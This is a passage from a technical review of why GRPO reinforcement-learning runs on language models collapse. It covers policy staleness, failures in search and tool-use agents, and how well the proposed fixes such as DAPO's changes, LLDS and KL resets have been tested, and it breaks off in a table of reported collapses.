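Numerical mismatch arises when two programs run the same weights. In many systems the weights also differ, because the model that samples the responses is several updates behind the model that learns from them. Developers accept this staleness because it saves time. Responses vary widely in length, and a synchronous system cannot update the weights until the longest response in each batch is finished, which leaves many chips idle. An asynchronous system samples and trains at the same time on separate chips, and copies the updated weights to the sampler at intervals.

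### How the distance builds up between synchronizations

Suppose the system copies the weights every $S$ updates. Right after a copy, the learner and the sampler are identical. Staleness then grows by one with each update until it reaches $S-1$, and the next copy resets it to zero. With a constant learning rate $\eta$ and a current staleness of $k$, the distance between the learner's weights $\theta_t$ and the sampler's weights $\phi_t$ is

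$$\theta_t - \phi_t = \eta\,(u_{t-k} + \cdots + u_{t-1})$$

where $u_j$ is the direction and relative size of update $j$. AdamW, a standard optimizer, rescales the updates so that each weight usually moves by no more than about $\eta$ at a time.

The number of updates alone doesn't determine how far apart the two policies are, because the distance also depends on the learning rate and the direction of each update. With $S = 32$ and $\eta = 10^{-7}$, a weight that moves by $\eta$ in the same direction every time ends the cycle $31 \times 10^{-7} = 3.1 \times 10^{-6}$ away from the sampler's copy. With $S = 8$ and $\eta = 4 \times 10^{-7}$, it ends $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$ away, almost as far, although the staleness is only 7. If the 31 moves in the first case were in random directions, they would mostly cancel, and the typical distance would be about $5.6 \times 10^{-7}$.

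### The grid of synchronization intervals and learning rates

Song and colleagues varied $S$ and the learning rate together to find out which GRPO runs collapse and when. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset and tested them on another 5,000. Each update used eight responses to each of 256 prompts, with a clipping range of 0.2, a KL weight of 0.001 and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. The learning rate stayed constant within each run, and GRPO's ordinary clipping was the only correction for staleness.

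To date a collapse, Song and colleagues found the first copy of the weights whose responses showed the severe drop in reward, and counted the updates the learner had made when the system took that copy. They called a run stable if it had not collapsed by the time they stopped it. The 1B and 3B models gave the same results, with collapse at these updates:

| $S$ | $\eta = 10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
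|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of the synchronization interval $S$ and the learning rate $\eta$. Every run with $S\eta \le 1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run with $S\eta \ge 3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ collapsed. Doubling the synchronization interval therefore halves the highest safe learning rate.

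The time of collapse followed a different rule. In all nine collapsing configurations for each model, the number of updates $t$ multiplied by the learning rate came to the same total:

$$t\,\eta = 3.2 \times 10^{-5}$$

At a given learning rate, the runs that collapsed did so at the same update whatever the value of $S$.

For example, the run with $\eta = 10^{-7}$ and $S = 32$ has a product $\eta S$ of $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$, on the unstable side of the boundary. It collapses at update $3.2 \times 10^{-5} / 10^{-7} = 320$, the tenth synchronization. With $S = 16$ and the same learning rate, the product is $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ and the run is stable.

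A lower learning rate can therefore either prevent a collapse or only delay it. At $S = 32$, cutting the rate from $10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-7}$ delays the collapse from update 32 to update 160, so a run stopped at update 100 would seem to have avoided it. If a similar rule held for the mismatch experiments of Zhang, Li and colleagues, their tenfold cut in learning rate would only delay the failure from about step 300 to about step 3,000.

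To check that the stable runs would not simply collapse later, Song and colleagues trained the 3B model at $S = 32$ with four lower learning rates, from $8 \times 10^{-8}$ down to $5 \times 10^{-8}$. Under the timing rule, the run at $8 \times 10^{-8}$ would collapse at update 400 and the run at $5 \times 10^{-8}$ at update 640. All four runs were still stable after about 1,400 updates. These runs also narrow the boundary for this model to between $2.56 \times 10^{-6}$ and $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$.

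Song and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a larger model from another family, on the DAPO team's problems at $S = 16$. At the three higher learning rates, it collapsed at updates 64, 128 and 320, which fits the timing rule with a total of $6.4 \times 10^{-5}$, twice the Llama figure. At $10^{-7}$, the run remained stable for about 800 updates, although under the rule it should have collapsed at update 640. The training data also changed, so the doubled total may not be due to the model.

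### Seed repeats and a late warning

Most of the grid used one random seed per configuration, but Song and colleagues repeated the 3B runs at $S = 32$ with three seeds. At each of the four learning rates in the table, all three runs collapsed in the same rollout batch. Before the collapse, their average rewards per batch differed by no more than 0.02. At $2 \times 10^{-7}$, all three also showed the same partial drop one batch earlier.

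The three seeds also agreed at the four lower rates, where every run was stable for 500 updates. Collapse was predicted before then at $8 \times 10^{-8}$ and $7 \times 10^{-8}$, but not at the two lowest rates, where the evidence of lasting stability comes from the single-seed runs of 1,400 updates.

Song and colleagues found that the similarity between consecutive gradients was of limited use for predicting collapse. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In stable runs it could rise at first, while the reward was climbing, and then settled near zero. In the quickest collapses it was high for much of the run. Near the boundary, at $S = 32$ and $\eta = 10^{-7}$, it fell to about 0.05, as in a healthy run, and rose again only shortly before the reward dropped. This happened with all three seeds, and the pattern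 was similar for Qwen3-8B at $2 \times 10^{-7}$. A run with low similarity can therefore still collapse.

The exact agreement in the table is partly due to how the study measured time. With $S = 32$, the system takes a new copy only every 32 updates. At $\eta = 10^{-6}$, the first new copy had already failed, so the failure could have begun at any of the first 32 updates. Song and colleagues calculate that, in a simplified model, the Llama results fit any total between $2.88 \times 10^{-5}$ and $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. The seeds could also have failed at different updates within a batch without anyone noticing.

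The seed repeats cover one model at one value of $S$, and the evidence that timing doesn't depend on $S$ comes only from the two Llama models. The grid has no run with $S = 1$ to show how the same learning rates behave without staleness. Since vLLM sampled the responses and FSDP2 computed the updates, numerical mismatch between them may also have contributed. Many asynchronous systems limit staleness or adjust their updates for it, and their boundaries could be quite different. These results therefore can't be used to choose a safe learning rate for other systems, but a developer could find a new system's boundary with a similar coarse grid.

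### The proposed explanation

The two rules are empirical, but Song and colleagues also offer a theory of why they hold. In their theory, learning from stale samples biases the gradient, partly because the responses come from an older policy and partly because the importance ratios compare the current policy with that older one. They prove that if the gradient changes smoothly, this bias is at most a constant times the distance between the learner and the sampler. This bound therefore grows with $S\eta$ and returns to zero at each synchronization.

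The proof limits the size of the bias but leaves its direction open. The bias could push the learner further the way it is already going, or pull it back. The theory assumes that it pushes further. Above a certain value of $S\eta$, the push is strong enough compared with the random noise in the gradients for the learner to keep drifting the same way from one cycle to the next. AdamW caps the speed of the drift, so the distance travelled depends on the number of updates times the learning rate. The run collapses once the weights leave the region where GRPO's objective is a reliable guide. If the edge of that region is a distance $R$ away and the learner drifts at speed $v$ per unit of learning rate, then

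$$t\,\eta = \frac{R}{v}$$

In this account, $S$ helps determine whether the drift sustains itself. Once the drift reaches full speed, $S$ has little further effect on its timing.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is one possible source of the push. Suppose the sampler solves a problem 20% of the time and the learner has improved to 30%. The stale rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.40, while fresh ones would have 0.46, so dividing by the stale value makes the update about 15% too large. If the success rate has instead risen from 70% to 80%, the stale standard deviation is too large and the update is too small. The effect speeds up learning on hard problems and slows it on easy ones. This calculation considers the effect alone and assumes large groups. The effect disappears with groups of two or three, and clipping tends to work against the drift.

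Song and colleagues list the measurements that could test the theory but do not claim to have made them. Researchers would need to compare stale and fresh gradients at the same weights, check whether the updates keep pointing in the same direction after each synchronization, and measure how far the weights move. The two rules could hold even if the theory is wrong.

### Collapse in models that use tools

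Models that learn to use tools have collapsed with far less staleness than this. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer factual questions using a search engine. The model writes a query, the software inserts the passages it finds, and the model searches again or answers. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. Jin, Zeng and colleagues excluded the retrieved passages from the loss because the model didn't write them, and this made training more stable. Their system works with both PPO and GRPO.

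*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO training of this kind often ends in a sudden fall in reward, while PPO is comparatively stable. It cites the same pattern in SimpleTIR, which trains models to run code, and in ZeroSearch, which replaces the search engine with a simulated one. *R-Search* (2025), however, reports strong results with both algorithms on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and GRPO learned faster and reached a higher reward than PPO. It combined several rewards, which may have helped.

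In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to solve mathematics problems by writing Python code. Training went smoothly when the model wrote a single response with at most one block of code, but when it could read the output of its code and continue over several turns, the gradient norm spiked repeatedly and performance collapsed.

Like Lu, they trace the problem to unfamiliar tool output, which leads the model to sample more improbable tokens. Those tokens then enter the next turn's context and make it even more unfamiliar. In one example, the model's confidence was high in the first turn and lower in the second and third, and its output in the fourth was nonsense.

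Improbable tokens also produce large gradients. For a sampled token $c$, the gradient with respect to the logits is proportional to

$$\rho\,|\hat{A}|\,\sqrt{1 - 2P(c) + \sum_j P(j)^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the importance ratio, $\hat{A}$ is the advantage and $P$ gives the policy's probabilities. If there are two candidates with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the square root is 0.014 when the model samples the likely one and 1.4 when it samples the other, about 100 times as large. In wrong responses, a large unclipped ratio can add to this.

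The remedy in *SimpleTIR* is to leave a whole response out of the update if it contains what Xue and colleagues call a void turn, in which the model produces neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. The table gives the highest scores within 1,000 updates, in per cent.

| Training method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multi-turn GRPO | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Ignoring the least probable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
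| Ignoring the tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Stopping at a void turn but keeping the response | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Leaving out responses with void turns | 50.5 | 88.4 |

Ignoring the improbable tokens barely helped, which is some evidence against the idea that they cause the collapse. Xue and colleagues reply that the thresholds for ignoring tokens are hard to set, and that another problem remains because a response gets one reward for all its turns. When the last turn fails, the update also penalises the sound reasoning in earlier turns, so the model may learn to avoid using several turns.

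### How training can make correct answers less likely

Deng and colleagues base their explanation on the shared reward. They describe a failure they call Lazy Likelihood Displacement, in which the probability of a correct response stays flat or falls after an update that should have raised it.

In one of their examples, the question is who won the 2015 grand final of Australia's National Rugby League. Two responses search for almost the same words and retrieve the same match report, but the one that answers "North Queensland Cowboys" gets a reward of 1 and the one that answers "North Queensland" gets 0. The update then reinforces the search in the first response and penalizes nearly the same search in the second.

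The runs sampled five responses per question. If one is correct and four are wrong, the correct one gets an advantage of +2 and each of the others gets −0.5. If all five begin with the same query, each token of the query gets one upward push of 2 and four downward pushes of 0.5. These cancel exactly, so the model learns nothing about the query, even though it was a good one.

For the probability to fall, the wrong responses have to push harder than the correct ones. Deng and colleagues derive a quantity that compares the two. In simplified notation, for a correct response with internal states $h^+$, it is

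$$G = a^- \sum_{\text{wrong}} \alpha\,\langle h^+, h\rangle \;-\; a^+ \sum_{\text{correct}} \alpha\,\langle h^+, h\rangle$$

The sums run over the tokens of the wrong and correct responses in the group, which are weighted by $a^-$ and $a^+$ respectively. The product $\langle h^+, h\rangle$ measures how similar the model's internal states are at two tokens, and $\alpha$ measures how closely its prediction errors at those tokens agree. As $G$ grows, the probability of the correct response rises less or starts to fall.

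Wrong responses do the most damage when they resemble correct ones and contain improbable tokens. Similarity matters because the model uses the same weights for every token, so training against one passage also affects similar passages. Improbable tokens matter because they produce larger prediction errors. The error is 0.9 for a token with probability 0.1, compared with 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9.

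This can feed on itself. When responses become less probable, wrong ones push harder, which makes correct responses less probable still. Deng and colleagues call this a death spiral, and describe three phases in a GRPO run on questions from the Natural Questions dataset:

| Phase | Probability of correct responses | Reward | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stagnation | Almost constant | Rises | – |
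| Steady decay, steps 60 to 120 | Falls slowly | Still rises | Stable |
| Acceleration, after about step 120 | Falls sharply | Starts to fall | Grows rapidly, then explodes |

Token entropy rose slowly and then exploded before the collapse, while response length and the share of valid searches hardly changed. In one late example, the model was asked for the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham* and wrote a long passage of random words instead of a search query. After an error message, it searched but still gave the wrong answer.

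The fall in probability and the rise in entropy are not fully independent, because a policy's entropy will usually rise if its own responses become less probable. Deng and colleagues provided better evidence with a test that kept the responses fixed. For each question, they started from the same saved weights, made a single GRPO update and measured the change in the probability of the correct responses. At steps 120 to 140, this probability fell for more than half of the questions tested, which were sampled from the first 50 in the training set.

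By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses opened with a search that found the same documents as a correct response, which is the overlap the theory requires. The probability of the opening search fell faster than that of the next turn, as expected if training kept penalizing good searches. PPO might suffer less because its value network can, in principle, give a good search a different advantage from the bad answer that follows it.

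Staleness alone seems unlikely to explain these collapses. The runs split each batch of 512 into two mini-batches, so the sampler was never more than one update behind. Plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct collapsed around step 200. If every step made two updates at the runs' learning rate of $10^{-6}$, $t\eta$ had reached about $4 \times 10^{-4}$ by then, more than twelve times the total for the Llama runs. The comparison is rough because that total depends on the model and the data.

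### Protecting the probability of good responses

Clipping can't prevent this kind of fall. It limits how far an update pushes a token in the direction of its own advantage, but here the probability of a correct token falls because of pushes on other responses. Deng and colleagues therefore add a penalty called LLDS to the loss:

$$L_{\text{LLDS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{turns}} \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_k \Delta_k > 0\Big] \sum_k \max(0, \Delta_k), \qquad \Delta_k = \ln \pi_{\text{old}}(y_k) - \ln \pi_\theta(y_k)$$

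$y_k$ is a token the model wrote, $\Delta_k$ is the fall in its log-probability since it was sampled, and $N$ is the number of tokens. The sum covers only responses whose advantage is zero or positive. The bracket equals 1 if the turn as a whole has become less probable and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the log-probabilities of three tokens in a turn have changed by −0.30, +0.10 and −0.05. The turn's total log-probability has fallen by 0.25, so the penalty applies to the two tokens whose log-probabilities fell and comes to 0.35 before averaging. If the middle token had gained 0.50 instead, the turn would have become more probable and there would be no penalty.

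The penalty starts at zero for every batch because the policy has not yet moved from the copy that sampled the batch. With two updates per batch, the penalty can affect only the second, and it can't undo losses from earlier batches.

Even so, none of the four Qwen2.5 models that Deng and colleagues trained collapsed with LLDS, while all four collapsed within 300 steps with plain GRPO. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an LLDS weight of 0.01 only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, while a weight of 0.2 prevented it for at least the 500 steps shown.

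The table gives average exact-match scores, in per cent, over seven question-answering benchmarks. The format-reward column comes from *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), where the model got extra reward for laying out its reasoning and searches correctly.

| Model | PPO | GRPO | GRPO with format reward | GRPO with LLDS |
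|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 30.3 | 31.2 | 38.2 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.5 | 33.6 | 31.9 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 43.1 | 35.0 | 42.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.5 | 39.6 | 37.8 | 48.3 |

The gains over plain GRPO are large, but they don't come from a matched comparison. Deng and colleagues took the PPO and GRPO scores from *Search-R1*, where the GRPO score came from the best checkpoint before the collapse, and they reduced the maximum number of turns from four to three in their own runs. A run that doesn't collapse can also train for longer. On the two base models, a format reward alone raised GRPO's score by seven points, so plain GRPO may have scored lower there partly because of trouble with the search format.

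Stable training was not enough for the models to learn to search well. With LLDS, Qwen2.5-3B-Base still searched only once per question. When Deng and colleagues weakened the penalty on final-answer tokens, the model searched more than twice per question on average, and its score rose from 36.0% to 44.0%.

The experiments with different penalty weights support the claim that falling probabilities help cause the collapse, since protecting those probabilities prevented it. But LLDS also slows the policy's movement in general, much as a KL penalty does. The runs used a KL weight of only 0.001, so they don't show whether a stronger KL penalty would have worked as well. LLDS also raised the average score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 33.1% to 45.1% under GSPO, which fits the explanation because GSPO too gives every turn of a response the same advantage.

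## How well the credited fixes have been tested

Most of the evidence for these fixes comes from the teams that proposed them. The best-known example is a table in *DAPO* that reports Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 as the team added five changes to plain GRPO. Each row keeps the changes above it.

| Change added | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 30 | – |
| Overlong filtering | 36 | +6 |
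| Clip-Higher | 38 | +2 |
| Soft overlong punishment | 41 | +3 |
| Token-level loss | 42 | +1 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 | +8 |

Together the changes added 20 points, but the gain listed for each is much less certain because it depends on the order in which the team added them.

When changes are added one at a time, the credit each one gets can depend on the order. Suppose two changes that deal with overlong answers each raise the score from 30 to 36 alone, and to 37 together. Whichever is added first gets credit for six points, and the other for one. Overlong filtering and soft overlong punishment could overlap in this way. Dynamic sampling was added last, when Clip-Higher was already keeping the answers varied, so its eight-point gain might have been larger or smaller on plain GRPO.

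*DAPO* adds its five changes one at a time and reports only one of the 120 possible orders. Testing every combination of the changes would take 32 runs. Leaving each change out of the final recipe in turn would take only four more runs, because the run that scored 42 points already has every change except dynamic sampling.

*DAPO* does not report a second training seed for any row. Each score is an average over 32 evaluations of the same trained model, which reduces noise from sampling answers but not variation between training runs. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each score comes from 960 answers, and at 40% accuracy the standard error from sampling alone could be as large as 1.6 points. Gains of one or two points are therefore hard to tell from chance, even before allowing for differences between training runs. *DAPO* also warns that small changes in data or settings can grow into large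 differences during training.

The table also reports accuracy rather than collapse. The team bases its claim that the token-level loss made training more stable on curves of entropy and response length.

### Adding a fix and taking it away

In a much larger study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8B model to solve mathematics problems. They started with a recipe like GRPO, with Clip-Higher and no KL penalty, and tested changes to it. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, undid one choice at a time, and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours.

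To compare the runs, they fitted a curve to accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the computing time, $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, $A$ is the ceiling that accuracy approaches, and $B$ sets how steeply accuracy climbs. At $C_{\text{mid}}$, the model has made half of its total gain. If a model starts at 0.30 with a ceiling of 0.60 and $B = 2$, it reaches 0.45 at $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 0.54 at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$.

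The effect of a fix depended heavily on the rest of the recipe. In the early tests, calculating the model's final layer in a 32-bit format, which reduces training-inference mismatch, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing the 32-bit layer from the complete ScaleRL recipe made little difference to the same 8B model, although the layer did help a larger mixture-of-experts model. Similarly, the CISPO loss had a much higher ceiling than DAPO's loss in the early tests, but within ScaleRL the two reached similar ceilings and CISPO's only advantage was efficiency ($B$ of 2.01 against 1.77).

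Khatri and colleagues ran the full recipe three times. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so they treat differences below 0.02 as noise. The early gain from the 32-bit format is well above that margin. But they report repeats only for the full recipe, which was stable. Results from a recipe that sometimes collapses could vary far more between runs.

They also found that it made little difference whether they divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or by neither. This is compatible with the choices13k case, where removing that division was part of the fix, because rewards there varied continuously. With 16 responses and rewards of 1 and −1, any group containing both rewards has a standard deviation of at least 0.48, so the division can't magnify a trivial difference.

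The fitted curve can only rise, so it cannot predict whether a run will collapse. It only predicts how well the run will perform if it stays stable.

### Comparing PPO, GRPO and DAPO

In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with each of the three algorithms. The training task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model trained with DAPO without dynamic sampling scored 53.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 50.8% for GRPO, 50.3% for PPO and 48.4% for the untrained model. On three other benchmarks, the trained models were between 0.1 and 2.9 points apart. Lian reports no repeated runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

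In one parameter test, an entropy bonus lowered PPO's accuracy over 520 steps, whereas the adaptive bonus that Jin, Gao and colleagues added to GRPO raised AIME accuracy slightly. Keeping entropy up can evidently help or hurt, depending on the strength of the bonus and the task.

Tests of dynamic sampling also conflict. In Lian's runs, it did not improve accuracy and made each step more than 25% slower. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an Nvidia report on long training runs, found that it sped up learning. Khatri and colleagues got a higher performance ceiling by dropping the prompts whose answers all agreed, without sampling replacements.

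Lian suggests that dynamic sampling removes correct answers and leaves the model to learn from worse ones. But the method in *DAPO* discards whole prompts, and only those that would have contributed no gradient. If dynamic sampling did harm the Countdown runs, it probably did so in some other way.

### The dispute over the KL penalty

*DAPO* leaves out the KL penalty so that the model can move far from its starting point. The Nvidia team reply that this argument applies mainly to base models. They kept a small penalty and started with a model that already wrote coherent reasoning because DeepSeek had trained it to imitate R1. The two teams' runs also differ in almost every other respect. The table includes the largest ScaleRL run, which also used no penalty.

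| | *DAPO* | *Scaling Up RL* | ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-32B base | 1.5B model trained to imitate R1 | 8B model fine-tuned on reasoning |
| Tasks | Mathematics | Mathematics, code, science, puzzles, following instructions | Mathematics |
| KL weight | 0 | 0.0001, with resets | 0 |
| Duration | Half the steps of DeepSeek's run from the same base | About 16,000 GPU-hours in eight stages | 100,000 GPU-hours, 7,400 steps |

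ScaleRL shows that long training doesn't always need a KL penalty if the starting model can already reason. The penalty may still help a smaller model trained on more varied tasks.

*Scaling Up RL* directly compares three countermeasures with plain GRPO, whose entropy fell sharply early in training and stayed low. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.0001, Clip-Higher and an adaptive entropy bonus each reduced the fall to some degree. The Nvidia team chose Clip-Higher and the KL penalty together for their final recipe, but tested them only separately here, so the comparison can't show whether the penalty adds anything once Clip-Higher is in place. The report also includes no runs repeated with different seeds.

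Experiments with larger KL weights also disagree, and there is no sign of a single weight that works across tasks. In Lian's GRPO runs, weights of 0.0075 and 0.01 gave the best accuracy, smaller ones were no better, and 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, was much worse. Group size also mattered, as Lian's DAPO run with only two responses per group and no KL penalty had large gradients and performed poorly. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) reports that a weight of 0.01 made coding models worse.

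Resetting the reference model partly answers the objection to the KL penalty in *DAPO*. As the policy moves away from a fixed reference, the penalty grows until it can dominate the loss and stall learning. Each reset replaces the reference with the latest policy, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves between resets but not how far it moves in total.

The best evidence for resets comes from the end of the Nvidia run's first stage. When the team continued training without a reset, the score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. When they reset the reference model and trained with the same settings, validation scores kept improving. But they also cleared the optimizer's running averages of past gradients at the same time, so either reset could have made the difference. Separating the two effects would take three runs restarted from the same weights, two with one reset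 each and one with neither. At some later resets, the team also changed the data, the reward or the number of rollouts.

Combining the KL penalty, Clip-Higher and dynamic sampling didn't prevent every failure either. The third stage used all three, and it ended when responses suddenly grew longer because the model was repeating its answers instead of stopping. The team then added a penalty for responses that didn't end properly.

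### Preventing a collapse or postponing it

In a short test, a fix that only slows the failure can appear to prevent it. For example, the Nvidia team found that a sampling temperature of 0.6 made early training unstable, while 1.2 kept it steady. But the higher temperature only started the model at a higher entropy, which then continued to decline, so the team concluded that it "merely delays" entropy collapse.

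If a run without the fix collapses at step $T$, and the fix slows the drift by a factor of $c$, collapse will come at about step $cT$, and a test has to run well past that point. When the fix is a lower learning rate, the timing rule of Song and colleagues gives $c$, so a test at a fifth of the original rate needs at least $5T$ steps.

For other fixes, engineers can estimate $c$ from a warning signal. Suppose the truncation rate rises from 2% to 10% in the 300 steps before a collapse, but only from 2% to 4% over the same period with the fix. The drift is four times slower, so the run with the fix should continue well beyond step 1,200. That length is a minimum because some signals barely move until just before the reward drops. If the signal doesn't rise at all, a longer run is stronger evidence that the fix works, but no run can prove that collapse will never happen.

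Most tests did not run far past the point where collapse was expected, so the fixes may only have delayed it. Plain GRPO lasted about 200 steps, so the LLDS run that stayed stable for 500 can't rule out a threefold delay, which would put collapse at about step 600. Song and colleagues' run at their lowest learning rate went only a little over twice as long as their timing rule predicted it would take to collapse.

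The ScaleRL study shows that a short test can easily miss the problem. Its original recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of responses were hitting the length limit. Most of the early tests lasted 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, so they ended at about the time the instability began. In later runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, most variants that reversed one design choice still reached a similar performance ceiling, so no single choice seems to have been essential over that period.

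Comparing GPU-hours can exaggerate how much longer ScaleRL lasted than the original recipe, though. The early runs took about 1,500 GPU-hours per 1,000 steps, which puts the original recipe's failure at roughly 2,300 steps. The largest ScaleRL run used 29 times as many GPU-hours as the original recipe had used when it failed, but with larger batches it took only about three times as many steps.

### Models narrowed before reinforcement learning

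Some models lose much of their variety in an earlier training stage. In a paper at an ICML 2026 workshop, Aphale and Liu fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on worked solutions to 5,000 coding problems, making from 1 to 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained every version for 400 steps of GRPO with Clip-Higher.

More fine-tuning raised single-attempt accuracy before GRPO from 15.1% to 18.7%, while entropy fell from 0.227 to 0.120. But the best Pass@10 reached during GRPO, averaged over three seeds, dropped from 80.6% to 48.1%. In one run of the most heavily fine-tuned version, single-attempt accuracy had fallen to 2% by step 200. At that rate, about 85% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct one and so contribute no gradient.

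Aphale and Liu tried two remedies, with one seed each. One was a KL penalty during GRPO. The other was label smoothing during the fine-tuning, which trains the model to spread a tenth of its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. (The slides by Aphale and Liu describe these as entropy regularization and label smoothing during reinforcement learning, which doesn't match the paper.)

| Passes and remedy | Single-attempt accuracy before GRPO | Best Pass@10 during GRPO |
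|---|---|---|
| 1 pass | 13.7% | 82.4% |
| 1 pass, KL weight 0.01 | 13.7% | 68.4% |
| 5.8 passes | 18.7% | 52.7% |
| 5.8 passes, KL weight 0.01 | 18.7% | 46.1% |
| 5.8 passes, label smoothing | 60.0% | 21.4% |

Neither remedy worked, but this result is narrow. Aphale and Liu tried only one KL weight, without tuning it, and did not test Clip-Cov or other methods designed to preserve entropy. A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, performed about equally well after GRPO regardless of how long they had fine-tuned it beforehand.

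The label-smoothing result is hard to interpret. A model's Pass@10 can't be lower than its single-attempt accuracy on the same problems, so either the model lost most of its ability in the first 50 steps, before the first evaluation, or the two columns aren't comparable. A separate evaluation with 128 samples per problem gives some reason to suspect that they aren't comparable. In that evaluation, Pass@10 after GRPO was 59.7% for one pass of fine-tuning and 55.3% for 5.8 passes. This gap is about 4 points, compared with 33 points between the best scores during training, so long fine-tuning may be much less harmful than it first appears.

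### The strongest test of each fix

| Fix | Symptom | Strongest test | What remains confounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-Higher | Near-identical answers | Jin, Gao and colleagues varied both clipping limits; final entropy was 0.539 instead of 0.018 | Mean accuracy fell slightly, so the benefit depends on the measure |
| Clip-Cov and KL-Cov | Near-identical answers | Two outside comparisons, with small gains or losses | Both used a 7B model already specialised in mathematics |
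| Dynamic sampling | Stalled learning when groups agree | Comparisons with and without it by Lian and in *Scaling Up RL*, with conflicting results | Different tasks and models; no reported repeats |
| KL penalty | Near-identical answers; drift | GRPO with and without it in *Scaling Up RL* | No test of whether it adds to Clip-Higher |
| Reference reset | Late fall in accuracy | Continued training against a reset in *Scaling Up RL* | The optimizer was reset too |
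| Dr. GRPO's constant divisor | Runaway length in wrong answers | Direct comparison with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B | Dr. GRPO also drops the division by standard deviation |
| Overlong filtering and soft punishment | Noisy rewards from truncation | Gains of 6 and 3 points in *DAPO* | Fixed order; no reported repeats |
| ACOER | Abrupt shortening | 1,200 steps on Qwen3-1.7B, where several other brevity rewards failed | It changes the length target and the bonus weight together |
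| Matching sampling and training exactly | Falling reward | VeXact comparisons, with three seeds for GRPO | Mathematics only; mostly small models |
| 32-bit final layer | Low accuracy ceiling | Added to and removed from recipes by Khatri and colleagues | The effect depends on the loss and the model |
| Lower learning rate or more frequent synchronization | Sudden fall in reward | Grid by Song and colleagues, partly repeated with three seeds | No run without staleness; mismatch may contribute |
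| LLDS | Gibberish and falling reward in search agents | Four models that collapsed without it and not with it | It may work by slowing the policy, as a stronger KL penalty would |

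## How often collapse is reported and whether similar runs differ

The studies described so far report individual failures and a few small sets of runs with a known total. None of them counts every run a laboratory launched or surveys the field, so they cannot be used to estimate the overall share of launched runs that collapse.

In *EFRame*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give a typical account of a single failure. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images as well as text, on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems. In one run, the reward fell sharply while the gradient norm and entropy spiked. They write that GRPO and DAPO "occasionally" collapse, but don't give a number of runs.

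They attribute the problem partly to the growing share of groups whose answers all earn the same reward. If this happens in 80% of groups, only a fifth of the data provides a training signal, and the gradient becomes about $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ times as noisy relative to its size. Their method samples 20 more answers to any problem on which the first five all fail, and keeps only the correct ones. It also reuses answers with large advantages every five steps. The trained model scored 55.2% on Geometry3K, against 50.8% for GRPO and 38.4% before training.

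One failed run isn't enough to test this explanation. Wang and colleagues made four updates from each batch of 512 prompts, so stale data may have contributed to the failure. Deng and colleagues saw the same symptoms in their search agents but explained them differently.

In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the number puzzle Countdown, using GRPO with four random seeds, which fix the random choices in each run, such as the order of the problems. Two of the four models finished at 7.7% accuracy.

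### The reported collapses

The table leaves out runs that used a report's own proposed remedy.

| Report | Model | Algorithm | Runs disclosed | Runs collapsed | Symptom | Set up to provoke failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, main grid | Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 12 | 9 | Abrupt fall in reward | Yes, to find the limit of stability |
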